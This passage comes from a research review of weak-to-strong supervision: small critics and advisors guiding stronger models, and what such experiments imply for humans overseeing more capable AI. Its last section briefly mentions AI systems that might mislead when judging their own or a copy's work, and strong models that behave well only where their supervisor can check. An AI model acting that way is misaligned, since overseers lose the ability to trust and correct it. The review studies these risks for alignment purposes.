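Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, repeats four steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check rates the critique as relevant.
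4. Training adjusts the strong model so that, without the critique, it assigns the same probabilities to each next word of its original answer as it does with the critique in view.

Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a separate run on science questions, where Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised Qwen3-4B-Base, the score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but had fallen to 39.3% by the last round of training. Identifying the peak requires knowing the correct answers to the test questions.

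The filter also needs an answer key, so the weak model was not the only source of supervision. Jin and colleagues report no comparison with a strong model trained on its own correct revisions without a critic, so some of the improvement may come from the answer key.

#### Small critics with strong teachers

Xi and colleagues tested a small supervisor in 2024 by training a critic with 3 billion parameters and pairing it with actors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The critic helped actors of every size. The benefit to the larger actors almost vanished on GSM8K, where the problems are easy, but remained substantial on MATH, which has harder competition problems. Telling the critic which answers were wrong increased the gains, which suggests that it was better at explaining errors than at finding them.

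The critic was small, but GPT-4o wrote the critiques it was trained on, often with access to a correct solution and sometimes to the location of the error. The actors had also learned to revise from 8,000 GPT-4 examples. The experiment shows that a small model can give useful criticism to a larger one, but much of that criticism may have come from a stronger model.

### Learning from weaker models' mistakes

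A weak model's wrong answers can help a stronger model, even when the weak model writes no critiques. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 15,000 training problems. GPT-4o-mini sorted the mistakes into types, such as skipped steps and misread problems, and wrote a critique of each. A larger Qwen model read up to five of these examples before trying a new problem.

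The examples came from the types of mistake that the smaller models made most often. This works only if large and small models make similar mistakes, and Wu and colleagues found that they do. The combined ranking of mistake types for the three small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with only 0.46 for the small Llama models.

The next table shows how Qwen2.5-72B scored with different examples in its prompt, averaged over four maths tests.

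| Examples in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five correct solutions | 56.8% |
| Retrieved correct solutions | 57.4% |
| Weak models' wrong answers, without critiques | 57.3% |
| Generic critiques | 57.7% |
| Critiques with the types of mistake shuffled | 57.8% |
| Critiques matched to the family's common mistakes | 59.9% |

The weak models' wrong answers added only half a point by themselves. Critiques with shuffled types added one point, and matching the types added two more. The weak models therefore mainly contributed a record of what tends to go wrong, while a different model supplied the explanations. The advantage was much smaller against the strongest competing method on each test, usually majority voting. Among individual tests, it was statistically significant only on MATH, at 0.8 points.

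Examples from a model's own family also worked better than examples from another family. On three tests, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 71.6% with Qwen mistakes and 70.3% with Llama mistakes, and Llama-3.1-70B also scored 1.3 points higher with mistakes from its own family. Verifiers, by contrast, produced larger gains when they judged answers from other families. The two findings are compatible because a verifier needs to detect errors it would not make itself, whereas a list of warnings is most useful to a model that is likely to make those mistakes.

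### Small advisors for strong agents

Lingam and colleagues trained a small model to advise a commercial one on single questions. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to longer tasks, with advisors built on Qwen3-8B guiding Gemini and Claude agents. Before each of the agent's responses, the advisor either writes advice or gives none.

The advisor learns from its agent's successes and failures, and from corrections that another program, the reflector, proposes after each imperfect run. Some accurate corrections are useless. For example, suppose an agent searches for flights well but guesses the passenger's identification number when it books one. Advice to look up the number would prevent the failure. More detailed advice about searching would not change what the agent does, and learning to give it could make the advisor's other advice worse.

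Agrawal and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how this can limit learning. An advisor chooses between good and bad advice. Corrections from avoidable failures teach it to choose the good advice 80% of the time, while corrections from failures that no advice could prevent teach it to choose each equally often. If the two kinds of correction end up equally common, the advisor settles at choosing the good advice about 67% of the time. The problem gets worse as the advisor improves, because avoidable failures become rarer and unavoidable ones don't.

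Their method therefore filters the corrections. The advisor calculates how probable the agent's actual response was with the advice in view and without it:

c = average over the response's tokens of [log p(token, with advice) − log p(token, without advice)]

If c is close to zero, the advice probably made little difference to what the agent did, and the method drops that correction. It exempts corrections for moments when the advisor wrongly stayed silent, because c is always zero in those cases.

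The advisors scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools, than advisors trained on success and failure alone. They also beat advisors trained on the same number of randomly chosen corrections by 2.5 to 4.9 points across the two main tests. On tasks unlike those in training, they raised the agents' average scores by 2.7 to 3.6 points compared with agents working alone.

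*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) shows more clearly where an advisor's knowledge comes from. The agent it advised was a financial research system made by Samaya AI, Koyluoglu's employer, and already led FrontierFinance, a public benchmark of 220 questions. Koyluoglu ran the agent on 1,819 other questions using four strategies and graded every answer. A language model that could see the grades then chose from a fixed list the advice that would have helped most. The list excluded anything specific to one question. An 8-billion-parameter advisor learned to predict the chosen advice from the question alone.

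With the advisor, the agent met 56.6% of the benchmark's requirements, compared with 52.9% without it. The advised agent also scored slightly higher than the agent's high-effort version, which met 56.0%, and cost $1.14 per question instead of $1.81. The 52.9% comes from the public leaderboard rather than a paired run, but a separate validation set showed a similar benefit.

General reminders, such as covering every company named in the question equally, were the most important part of the advice. On the validation set, the language model's own advice raised the agent's score on essential requirements from 63.0% to 69.3%. Without the reminders, the score was 62.6%, so the rest of the advice did not raise the score by itself. The advisor doesn't need to be better at financial research than the agent to give such reminders. It has in effect studied 1,819 graded examples of the agent's work.

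### The two directions compared

| | Strong supervisor, weak actor | Weak labels, strong student | Weak critic or advisor, strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor passes on | Words, often including part of a solution | Answers or probabilities for many examples | Words, such as doubts, reminders and common mistakes |
| Whose weights change | Neither model's in the standard loop | The strong model's | Neither model's in the loop, but some methods train the actor or the advisor |
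| Starting score | The actor's alone | The weak supervisor's | The actor's alone |
| Upper reference score | The supervisor's alone | The strong model's after training on correct labels | None in general use |
| Effect of a wide gap | Errors are easier to see, but the actor may be unable to follow the advice | Better on language questions, worse on chess | Errors are harder to see, and there is little direct evidence on gains |

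PGR can't be compared between the columns. Applying Burns and colleagues' formula to Jin and colleagues' AIME result, with the critic's 40.0% as the weak score and the actor's 71.7% as the ceiling, gives a PGR of 1.10 for the revised score of 75.0%. But the actor would have had a PGR of 1.00 without any supervision. Dividing the gain by the headroom, as in a loop with a strong supervisor, gives −0.11, even though the score improved slightly.

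A strong supervisor can give a weak actor the solution, but getting the actor to use it is harder. A weak labeller can't provide solutions beyond its own ability, so any improvement past that level has to come from the student. It is therefore important that the student does not imitate the labeller too closely, whereas a weak actor with a strong supervisor usually fails because it doesn't follow the supervisor closely enough.

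### Gains without headroom

The supervisor affects the gain only through the fix and break rates, so Chen's rule that negative headroom brings a loss is wrong as a general claim. An actor with 71.7% accuracy improves if the fix rate is more than about 2.5 times the break rate, however badly the supervisor does alone.

Weak supervisors can certainly do harm, as GPT-5.5 did when it reviewed Claude's programs. Higher overall accuracy helps a supervisor, but it isn't necessary.

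What the weaker model contributes when the actor does improve is less clear. Sometimes it may only prompt another attempt, as the IFEval results suggest. On other tasks, checking takes less skill than answering, so a model can spot a broken word limit or a missing case in a solution it could not have written.

In the largest studies of small critics and advisors, much of the useful information came from sources other than the small models themselves. Xi and colleagues' critic learned from GPT-4o, and Koyluoglu's advisor learned from graded answers. These supervisors are weaker than their actors at the task itself, but they have information about likely errors that the actors lack, an advantage that solo accuracy doesn't measure.

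The weaker model may also solve some problems that the stronger one misses, as Zhang and Shrestha found. If the two models' errors on AIME were unrelated, Qwen3-1.7B would solve about 7 of the 17 problems that Qwen3-8B missed. The true number is probably lower, because both models tend to fail on the hardest problems, but two extra right answers would still be possible.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same strong actor a weak critic's comments, its own comments, irrelevant comments and a plain request to try again. Kim and colleagues' writing experiment had similar controls, but their trained supervisor was the same size as its actor, so the result doesn't show which explanation holds for weaker supervisors.

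### People as the weaker supervisor

Weak-actor rescues provide little evidence about whether people could correct an AI system more capable than they are, because in a rescue the supervisor is the more capable model. The experiments more closely resemble a person in the actor's role getting advice from a capable AI, such as a reviewer who reads an AI's critique before approving a program. They suggest that the reviewer will often fail to use good advice, and will sometimes abandon a correct judgement because of a false alarm. People may respond to advice differently from small language models, however. The supervisors also had no reason to mislead anyone, but an AI system judging its own work or a copy's might.

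Experiments with weak supervisors are more relevant, but most of them depend on someone knowing the right answers. Jin and colleagues used an answer key to filter critiques, Koyluoglu used graded answers to train the advisor, and Wen and colleagues' agents improved their methods by submitting them for scoring. No one would have those answers for work that people can't check. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which strong models behaved well on questions their weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on those it didn't, so a supervisor would see only the good behaviour.

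Burns and colleagues name two more reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could copy a human supervisor's errors much more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Today's models have also read plenty of human writing about the tasks in these tests, whereas no text demonstrates abilities that people don't have, so those abilities may be harder to bring out with weak labels. To check the analogy, Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors.
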